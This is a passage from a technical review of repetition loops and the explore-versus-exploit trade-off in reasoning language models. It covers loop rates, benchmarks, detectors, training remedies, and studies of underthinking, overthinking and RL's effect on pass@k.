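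When each token's probability is close to 1, a small change in it greatly affects how long a loop lasts. Suppose the repeated sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The chance of repeating the whole sentence is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and a model sampling at a temperature of 1 would repeat it four or five more times on average before writing something else. If each token has a probability of 0.9999, the average is about 500 more times.

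### Students that loop more than their teachers

To measure how common loops are, Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with 20 chains per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a chain as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. These are the results for greedy decoding:

| Model | Looping chains |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
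| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

A looser limit of ten tokens occurring ten times would have flagged 49% of QwQ-32B's chains. Nearly all the extra cases the team read were false alarms, such as a solution that used the same algebraic expression many times.

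If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loops to what they call errors in learning, meaning differences between the student's probabilities and those in its training data. The effect of size fits this explanation, because smaller models have more trouble matching their training data. The effect of difficulty also fits. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its chains on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it, with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

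Training on long traces seems to make small student models loop more. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find long, repetitive responses among wrong answers to competition problems. It flagged over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long DeepSeek-R1 traces, and a smaller share of those from models fine-tuned on shorter Gemini traces to the same questions. One looping chain contained the word "wait" 577 times and one paragraph 180 times.

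### A student that resets for ever

To see how errors in learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through a graph (a set of points joined by one-way links). A start point leads to a junction, where five separate paths branch off and only one reaches the goal.

Each training example lists the links, names the start and the goal, and gives a walk from one to the other. At each step, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Moving forward represents progress in a chain of thought, and going back, starting over.

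The only hard choice is at the junction, because every other point has a single way forward. Suppose the student can't tell the five paths apart. Over many examples, each path is the right one equally often, so the average loss at the junction is

$$-0.3\log q_0 - \frac{0.7}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log q_i$$

Here q₀ is the student's probability of going back, and q₁ to q₅ are its probabilities of taking each of the five paths. The loss is lowest when q₀ is 0.3 and each path gets 0.7 ÷ 5, or 0.14. If the student samples from these probabilities, it still moves forward 70% of the time. But greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, which is going back, since 0.3 is larger than 0.14. The student then cycles between the start and the junction forever. With n paths, this happens when 0.3 is larger than 0.7/n, which is true for three or more paths.

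By the temperature formula given earlier, the chance of going back from the junction falls from 100% under greedy decoding to 90% at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

"For ever" applies only to a student with no memory, whose probabilities depend only on where it is. A transformer reads the whole walk so far, so its probabilities can change as the walk gets longer. Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters, and some of its greedy walks escaped. But only 5.5% of them reached the goal, while picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. With shorter paths, the same network learned to choose correctly and didn't loop, but much smaller networks did. A two-layer network went back to the start about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network about 53 times.

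These figures come from the paper's latest version. A reader found a padding error in the original graph experiments, so the team retrained the affected networks. The main conclusions stayed the same.

### Small errors that persist

A network can also loop when no choice is hard to learn. In a second version of the graph task, each training walk follows a randomly chosen one of the five paths to its end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by around 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths at every visit. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The network took its preferred path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

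Pipis and colleagues call these *temporally correlated errors*. The network's second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks the second choice, so the network had no earlier choice of that path to copy. This suggests that the network was not just copying its earlier choices when it repeated an error.

A small change to the training walks removed these loops. Once a walk had tried a path, the probability of choosing it again fell by 0.1, and the other paths shared the difference. After one failed attempt, that path had a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four had 0.225. This gap outweighed the network's small errors. Under greedy decoding, the new network never tried a path twice and always reached the goal. Pipis and colleagues suggest that teachers' traces could likewise favour new approaches whenever a chain returns to an earlier decision,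 but they did not test this on a real reasoning model.

The graph task also shows where growing confidence in a repetition may come from. In the version with the hard choice, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant or fell as a walk looped. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability rose towards 1 with each repetition. At a temperature of 0.2, adding these loops to the training data raised the average number of returns per walk from 6 to 34. Repetition in a model's own output doesn't necessarily make it more confident, but a little repetitive training data, which is plentiful in web text, is enough to teach it this behaviour.

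### Why a higher temperature is only a partial remedy

Many developers recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. This works well when the errors that cause the loops are small. In the graph task with random paths, the network at a temperature of 1 reached the goal 99% of the time, in about as many steps as a perfect student.

When the choice of path is hard, sampling breaks the loop but doesn't help the network choose correctly. Pipis and colleagues trained a network on walks that sometimes explored a wrong path. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time and took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a network that had learned the walks perfectly. Similarly, OpenThinker3's chains rarely loop at high temperatures but are still much longer than QwQ-32B's.

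A higher temperature also seems to help less with restart loops. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures the share of failed chains on the 2025 AIME that repeatedly resumed from a step the model had already rejected. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 83% under greedy decoding to 48% with sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell from 52% to 38%. Sampling can change the wording of each attempt while the model repeats the same mistake.

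### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems of seven types that tend to cause loops. Three types involve long calculations, such as dividing 1 by 13,631 to 350 decimal places. The other four involve keeping track of many steps or conditions, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

Duan and colleagues distinguish number loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. They ran open models at a temperature of 0.6 and closed models at their default settings.

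| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
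| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Number loops occur in all kinds of models, but statement loops are mostly a problem of reasoning models. Temperature affects the two differently as well. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut statement loops from 61% to 4%, while number loops only fell from 31% to 15%. (The higher setting also let the model choose from more tokens.)

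Duan and colleagues' figures show statement loops becoming rarer as models get larger, in both the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. They still report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The trend is harder to see in their totals because these include number loops, which become more common with size in Qwen3. It is also harder to see when comparing models from different families, because the way a model was trained can matter more than its size.

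Some of the tasks make the rates hard to interpret. In one published example, the model must compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which may count as a number loop. In another, the model must find a shortest path through a four-dimensional grid, where each move changes one coordinate by 1. The coordinates sum to 0 at the start and 36 at the goal, and every point in between with a sum divisible by 3 is off limits. No path exists, because the sum must pass through 3 to reach 36. A model should notice this, but looping on an impossible problem is weak evidence of how it handles solvable ones.

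LoopBench is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often they loop in ordinary use. On the 2025 AIME, the same open models looped on 0 to 10% of problems at the same temperature. Almost none of the closed models looped on it.

### Before and during a loop

In statement loops, the idea usually starts repeating before the wording does. Duan and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for each sentence in a chain and sorted the averages into 200 groups by similarity. Before any text repeated, the chain was already cycling through the same few groups, with differently worded sentences that meant nearly the same thing. The reworded loop then became a verbatim one, as in OpenThinker3's attempt at the letter problem.

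These sentences often express doubt or announce another attempt. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal chains, words such as "but" and "wait" were unusually frequent just before the repetition started and received an unusually large share of the network's attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration of attention drives the loop. It could also be a symptom, because a model that can't solve a problem is likely to write such words whether or not it loops.

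Once a loop has started, attention helps to sustain it. The network attends mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, a pattern that Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. This pattern is normal in long texts and does harm only when the recent text repeats. After enough repetitions, the recent tokens are all copies of the same passage. The network then bases its next prediction mainly on those copies, which makes another copy more likely, and gives little weight to earlier text that might lead to a different continuation. This account is compatible with the graph experiments, which concern how a network learns to continue a repetition rather than which parts of the text it uses.

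### Detecting loops with software

The simplest detectors check only the text. Besides the 30-token test, developers use a rule from Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), which flags a passage that repeats at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters. This finds a loop much sooner than waiting for 20 occurrences, but a legitimate list or table can also trigger it.

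Tests that look for repeated text work poorly when the wording changes. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for all the rest. Each line had a different number, so no two lines were identical. The team's detector therefore ignores list numbers and looks for four matching entries in a row, as well as for short passages repeated at the end of the text. People checked 81 outputs and found that 88% of those the detector flagged were real loops, and that it had caught 82% of all the loops.

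For agents, which are models that act through software tools, a program can compare actions instead. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it makes the same tool call with the same inputs at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its runs. A second test flags consecutive reasoning steps that share more than 75% of their words. It caught an agent that kept writing "I am giving up" without actually giving up. Neither test would catch an agent that repeats a mistake with slightly different inputs and explains it in different words each time.

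A *repetition penalty* is meant to prevent loops without detecting them. It lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, including tokens that have to be repeated. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.15 (1 means no penalty) reduced loops in several cases. At 1.30, a Gemma model could no longer write working code in Rust, a programming language. It had already used the command "writeln!", so it switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, it kept writing until it reached the length limit. Duan and colleagues applied a milder penalty of 1.1 to every open model in their LoopBench tests, and that didn't solve the problem either.

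### Predicting a loop from internal states

Probes can give a warning before the text repeats. Duan and colleagues trained one to give each sentence a score x, which is higher when the model's internal vectors resemble those in a loop. Single scores are noisy, so their system adds them up:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here r is the average score in normal chains, so S stays near zero in normal text and grows when scores remain high. Suppose r is 1 and six sentences score 0, 3, 0, 3, 3 and 3. After each sentence, S is 0, 2, 1, 3, 5 and 7. One high score followed by a low one has little effect, but three high scores in a row push S up quickly. The system raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold for usually three to five sentences.

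Across eight models, this system predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal chains, a rate that Duan and colleagues call low but that would cause trouble in practice. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it caught 76% of loops and gave a false alarm in 28% of normal chains. If 50 of every 1,000 chains loop, it would catch 38 of them and interrupt 266 normal chains, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

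After an alarm, the system can insert an instruction to conclude and answer. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, 88% of chains in statement loops then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, compared with 80% when the instruction came only after sentences had started to repeat. Duan and colleagues did not measure how many of the answers were correct.

### Does the model notice?

A model may keep looping even when a probe can detect the loop from its internal state. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) finds that the vectors at paragraph breaks differ between looping and normal text, and calls the models "self-aware" when trapped. Yet they kept writing, and useless repetition took up more than 55% of their tokens on difficult science questions. The paper's remedy is software that cuts off the repetition and has the model continue from there.

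Zhang and colleagues also found that at the end of a repeated block, the token that ends the response was among the five most likely next tokens in 87.5% of cases, but the model didn't pick it. Models that got out of a loop often fell back into it.

Pipis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how often a model escapes a loop unaided. They cut two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping chains at three points and sampled 50 new continuations from each point, first with the student and then with its teacher, QwQ-32B. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation made real progress.

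| Where the chain was cut | Student, temperature 0.7 | Student, temperature 1 | Teacher, temperature 0.7 | Teacher, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter problem, start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Digit problem, first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Digit problem, start of the final loop | 10 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

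A small model can detect a loop and leave it, but often doesn't, and a stronger model does much better with the same text. Under greedy decoding, the student's new continuations from the contradiction repeated the mistake two or three more times before identifying it, then later got stuck listing sums of digits. When the teacher took over at that last point, it also looped in all five greedy continuations, although it had fixed the mistake every time it took over at an earlier point. The repetition in the student's text may have caused it to loop.

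These three points come from chains that Pipis and colleagues chose because they looped, so the counts don't give a general escape rate. The usual loop tests don't give one either, because a chain that repeats itself five times and then moves on doesn't reach their 20-occurrence threshold. The published rates therefore leave out many of the loops that models escape quickly.

Agents also sometimes recover from loops on their own. *DeLoop* (2026) uses these recoveries as training data. When an agent repeats an action and later does something different in the same run, training makes the new action more likely at the point of repetition and the repeated action less likely. The method leaves out loops from which the agent never recovers, because they contain no example of what to do instead.

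### Training loops away

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces doesn't reliably prevent loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reported this in January 2026 for a model small enough to run on a phone. SFT uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the trace instead of from its own output, so it isn't trained to leave loops that it has started itself.

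Liquid AI later developed a method that trains on the model's own loops. Software finds the first token of the first repetition. Training then lowers the probability of that token and raises the probability of up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. Another loss term keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were. In one early model, "the" was the most common first token, starting 11% of loops, while "Wait" started fewer than 3%. Suppressing "Wait" alone would therefore miss most loops, and suppressing words like "Wait" too strongly made reasoning worse.

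This method cut the loop rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. The model's benchmark scores rose, and it now did best at low temperatures. Some of the benefit that developers had attributed to higher temperatures may therefore have come from avoiding loops.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models based on K2-Horizon, tests the same method at larger sizes. The developers counted loops after each stage of training, using more than 9,000 responses per model at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

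| Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | After loop training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

SFT made every model loop more, and the two later stages removed nearly all the loops. RL tends to discourage loops because a looping chain never reaches an answer, so it earns no reward. A little RL may not be enough, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had only light RL, loops about as often as the version without RL.

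### How common loops are in 2026 models

Loop rates in 2026 depend heavily on the model and the task. The final Jais 3 models looped in about 1% of responses or fewer, even at temperatures below those their developers recommend. Lazaridis and colleagues found loops in 46 of 384 responses (12%) from four Gemma 4 models at a temperature of 0.7. They had chosen mostly list prompts known to cause trouble, so loops would be less common in ordinary use. Editing a few internal units in each model, and only two in one of them, reduced the number of looping responses to 12.

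When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer responses, the two larger Gemma models still failed in another way. They spent thousands of tokens correcting and rephrasing a fact they apparently couldn't recall, such as the title of a television episode. The researchers call this "doom looping", while Liquid AI uses almost the same term for verbatim loops. As in the example of Bhutan's capital, checking doesn't help when a model can't recall the answer, so the only useful response is to acknowledge that and move on.

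Much less is known about the leading closed models. The 2025 versions of Claude and Gemini in LoopBench looped on about 5% of its problems, nearly always while writing out digits. Their developers can also use software to stop a loop before a user sees it, so low rates measured from outside don't show how often the models themselves get stuck.

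## Exploring new approaches and exploiting the current one

A chain can avoid loops and still waste tokens. It may drop an approach that was about to work, or keep checking an answer that was already right. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between *exploration*, trying a new approach, and *exploitation*, continuing with the current one. The chain's length is limited, so tokens used for one are not available for the other.

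### Continue, switch or stop

At any point a chain can continue with its current approach, switch to another, or stop and answer. Suppose the current approach needs 2,000 more tokens and has a 30% chance of giving the right answer. A new approach would need 5,000 tokens and has a 50% chance. If the two chances are independent and the model can tell when an approach has failed, its chance of success depends on the tokens left:

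| Tokens left | Current approach first | New approach first |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30% | 0% |
| 6,000 | 30% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 65% | 65% |

With 4,000 tokens, the new approach doesn't fit, so switching is a mistake. With 6,000, either approach fits but not both, and switching is the better choice. With 8,000, both fit, so the order doesn't affect the chance of success, but starting with the current approach uses fewer tokens on average (5,500 rather than 6,000).

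An approach becomes less likely to be sound as the chain grows without reaching an answer. Suppose an approach has a 60% chance of being sound, and that a sound approach has a 50% chance of producing the answer in each 2,000 tokens, while an unsound one never does. After 2,000 tokens without an answer, the chance that the approach is sound has dropped to 43%, and after 4,000 to 27%. Once there is an answer, it is better to stop when further checks are more likely to make it wrong than to correct it.

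A reasoning model has no explicit rule for choosing between continuing its current approach and trying a new one. It gives some probability to the next step of the current approach, some to a word like "Alternatively" and some to the marker that ends the reasoning, then samples one token. Training determines these probabilities. SFT passes on the teacher's habits, and RL reinforces any mixture of choices that reached right answers within the length limit. The resulting policy may take little account of how many tokens are left. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to a token budget even when the prompt stated one.

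### Leaving a good idea too early

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, coined the term *underthinking* for abandoning promising approaches too soon. They had a language model split chains from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into *thoughts*, stretches of text that each follow one approach. On average, wrong answers took 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between thoughts. This correlation doesn't show that switching causes errors, because hard problems cause more of both and would produce the same pattern even if switching did no harm.

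To find out whether the abandoned thoughts were any good, the team had two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judge whether each one could lead to the right answer. The underthinking score is then the share of a wrong chain that comes after its first good thought, averaged over N wrong chains:

$$\xi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i-g_i}{L_i}$$

Here L is the chain's length in tokens and g is the number of tokens up to the end of the first good thought. A chain with no good thought scores zero. In one example, QwQ started soundly by identifying two equations as ellipses, but dropped this approach after 411 tokens. It produced 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens, for a score of 0.95. DeepSeek-R1's average score was 0.37 on the 2024 AIME and 0.65 on the hardest problems in MATH-500.

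These scores depend on the accuracy of the judges, whose prompt included the correct answer. In a test on 90 thoughts, the judges passed 18% of the bad ones. If such errors are independent, a chain of seven bad thoughts has a 75% chance of containing at least one that passes. Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong chains contained a good thought, but judging errors alone could nearly explain that figure.

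The second experiment is better evidence because it changed the models' behaviour. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, a program subtracted 3 from the raw scores of words that signal a switch of approach. Under the softmax formula, a word with a 50% probability would drop to about 5%. On the 2024 AIME, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. But QwQ's switching words fell from 16.1 to 13.9 per chain, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 13.8 to 5.7. QwQ gained more accuracy even though its switching fell less, which is odd if less switching caused the gain. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea, without changing the scores, lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

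Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tested the penalty again on other models, along with a cruder method that blocks words such as "wait" throughout the chain. They also tested a training method of their own. The figures are accuracies on the 2024 AIME, averaged over eight runs:

| Model | Unchanged | Switching penalty | Words blocked | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 30.8% |
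| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

The penalty helped two models a little, hurt one and made almost no difference to the fourth. Blocking the words cut token use by 18% to 42% across four benchmarks, but it made three of the four models considerably less accurate on this exam. At least some switches and checks are therefore necessary on hard problems, and a remedy has to keep the useful ones while reducing the rest.

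### Sending a chain back to a promising idea

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep a model from abandoning promising thoughts while it writes the chain. When the model writes a word like "Alternatively", a second network scores the thought it is leaving. If the score is above 0.7, a program deletes the switch, inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea" and lets the model continue from there. The model needs the outside program because it can't remove text from its own stream.

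The paper measures underthinking by counting thoughts shorter than a set length, such as 100 tokens. These short thoughts were more common in wrong answers and on harder problems, and QwQ-32B had the most of the six models tested. These are again correlations, and the count is a weak measure of underthinking because it includes bad ideas that the model was right to drop after 50 tokens.

The reported gains from SmartSwitch are large. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, and the 7-billion-parameter one went from 30.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 exam. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 32 runs. On a 30-problem exam, such an average can take 961 different values, yet all ten AIME scores with SmartSwitch correspond to a whole number of problems. They look more like scores from single runs, where each problem is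 worth 3.3 points. The scoring network is also a separate 7-billion-parameter model, so part of any gain may come from its knowledge of mathematics rather than from longer thoughts.

SteadyThought builds the preference into the model instead. Peng and colleagues cut each training chain at its switches, which they found from set phrases and from places where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. For each thought, the model then wrote a new continuation from the problem and that thought alone, with switching words blocked. If this reached the right answer, they counted the thought as promising and trained the model to prefer the new continuation to what it had originally written. The loss is

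$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid Q,T)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid Q,T)-\gamma\right)$$

Q is the problem, T is the promising thought, y_w is the continuation that stays with that thought, and y_l is the original text after the switch. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants set before training. The loss falls as the model raises the average log-probability of the tokens in y_w relative to those in y_l. Dividing by length matters because y_l is usually much longer than y_w.

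After this training, the four models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens across four benchmarks, and their average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. They could still change course. When Peng and colleagues started chains with a wrong first thought, Qwen3-8B recovered in 26.6% of cases, up from 23.5% before training. The training data was in English, but the same model's chains on a Chinese exam also became 58% shorter and slightly more accurate, so the model had learned more than to avoid certain English words.

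This is the best evidence so far that many switches are wasted. It is less clear that the abandoned thoughts themselves helped. A model that restarts from a problem and one thought may solve the problem without using that thought, so on easy problems nearly any thought would count as promising. The gain for Qwen3-8B on the AIME is also only six more correct chains out of 240.

### Going back over old ideas

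The opposite fault is *overthinking*, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as spending tokens that bring little or no improvement. Marjanović and colleagues describe one form of it in DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o label the stages of 400 chains from four kinds of task and checked the labels by hand. A typical chain restates the problem, reaches a first answer, and then reconsiders it in a series of cycles. Long cycles are more common early on and usually set up the problem in a new way. Short cycles tend to re-examine an earlier setup, which the team calls *rumination*.

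One problem asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. DeepSeek-R1 soon reached the right answer, 720, by treating the three as a block. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240. By the thirteenth cycle it had returned to fixing seats, got 240 again and generated the question of which answer was correct. A later attempt gave 480. On an even simpler question, about 2 bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre, the chain kept returning to what "half that much" could refer to.

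This evidence is qualitative. The team did not count how often DeepSeek-R1 ruminates or compare chains with and without rumination, so the evidence shows that the behaviour exists but not how much harm it does.

The same paper has firmer results on length. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each problem on the 2024 AIME and sorted them into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Accuracy on multiplication followed the same pattern for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. DeepSeek-R1 was always right on numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always wrong above 12, regardless of chain length.

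Comparing chains on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the extra tokens caused the errors. A chain may be long because the model made a mistake early and never reached an answer it accepted. In other cases the extra reasoning does cause the error, because the model finds the right answer and then abandons it, as in the right-to-wrong changes described earlier. The paper gives an example of each but doesn't report how common each is.

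Cutting chains short is a more direct test. On GSM8K's school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average without a length limit. With a strict limit, it used about half as many and lost little accuracy. Much of the chain is therefore unnecessary on easy problems, though it mostly does no harm.

### Bursts of revision

Some revision is useful, so counting how often a chain backtracks is not very informative. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied when chains backtrack. They collected 6,000 chains from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with reasoning switched off, then scored each line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it backtracks. A *burst* is a run of at least two backtracking lines, with no more than 500 words between one and the next.

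If we count lines that scored at least 20, wrong chains on the 2024 exam averaged 4.8 bursts and right ones 1.9. The number of bursts mainly reflects length, because the median wrong chain had 14,898 words and the median right one 5,752, which gives both kinds roughly one burst per 3,000 words.

Timing separates right chains from wrong ones better. In the last 5% of a chain, more than 20% of lines in wrong chains backtracked, compared with 4% to 5% in right ones. Early backtracking did not signal a wrong answer, since over 90% of right chains backtracked and they first did so sooner than wrong ones, at about 2,000 words compared with 3,000. The contrast in bursts also appeared in two other models and on two other benchmarks, though it was small on GPQA's science questions.

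These results are correlational, and late revision may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. If the answer is settled before the end of a chain, the last lines present it; otherwise they contain further attempts. The figures also pool easy and hard problems, and hard problems produce more of the wrong chains, so difficulty could explain part of the correlation.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used the pattern to build a stopping rule, which they replayed on the finished chains. At a set length, a classifier looks at the backtracking so far and drops chains that seem likely to fail. After 2,000 words it dropped 22% of chains on the 2024 exam, and accuracy on the rest was 73.5%, compared with 73.2% with no rule. The paper compares the classifier with a weak baseline, a rule that drops every chain longer than 2,000 words, which gave 10.0%. At 5,000 words the classifier gave 68.2%, lower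 than with no rule, and at 12,000 words it gave 79.4%, slightly below the 80.6% from a plain length limit. Bursts may describe failing chains well, but these results don't yet support using them to decide when to stop a chain.

### Learning what to do after an answer

*Know When to Stop* is about training and adds no stopping rule when the model is in use. Lee and colleagues score each segment between stated answers, as described in the section on self-correction. They give less credit for repeated confirmations because models often confirm a right answer several times before abandoning it. In segments that lead to a wrong answer, the penalty grows with every token.

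A chain that finds the right answer and then leaves it also gets partial credit:

$$r = r_{\text{wrong}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

L_after is the number of tokens after the chain went astray, and δ sets the maximum bonus. A chain of 10,000 tokens that went astray 4,000 tokens before the end earns 60% of the maximum bonus. This term mattered most. Without it, average accuracy on the four benchmarks fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the original model's 55.7%.

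A simpler remedy is to reward correct chains for being short. That scored 56.9%, about the same as standard GRPO, and lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 61.8% to 58.5%. The segment method helped most on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, where it beat standard GRPO by 4.1 points. It also led the model to note and resolve more contradictions in its correct chains, so a model can get better at deciding when to stop without necessarily writing shorter chains.

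### When the base model overtakes

Exploration also happens across chains. Multiple attempts at a problem are more useful when they differ, and RL seems to make them more alike. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models were far better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts.

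An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After RL, the model is much more reliable on A but has lost B altogether. Such losses are likely because a rare solution seldom appears in a group of chains, so training seldom reinforces it, while training on other problems keeps changing the same parameters.

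In one of Yue and colleagues' own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On the 2024 AIME, a base model also solved nearly every problem that its RL-trained version ever solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write and does not give it new ones.

A base model that writes a thousand nonsensical chains will sometimes reach the right number by luck, so the team read chains for the GSM8K problems that were hardest for each model. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain. The results were similar on programming problems, where a program has to pass a series of tests and guessing is almost useless.

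With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its base model at every k. The experiments with up to 128 attempts left open whether SFT only elicits an ability or also teaches one. This result suggests that it also teaches, at least when a small model is trained on hundreds of thousands of traces from a strong teacher.

### Falling entropy

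One likely reason for the loss of variety is that RL makes a model more certain of each token. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. For the four-token example in the first section, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the first two tokens and almost zero for the others, the entropy is about 0.2.

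Entropy usually falls during RL because the reward depends on how often single chains succeed, not on how varied they are. Suppose one approach works 60% of the time and another 40%. A model earns the most reward by always choosing the first, even if the second solves some problems that the first can't. Each time the first succeeds, its tokens become more probable, so later groups contain more chains that use it and fewer that could reinforce the second.

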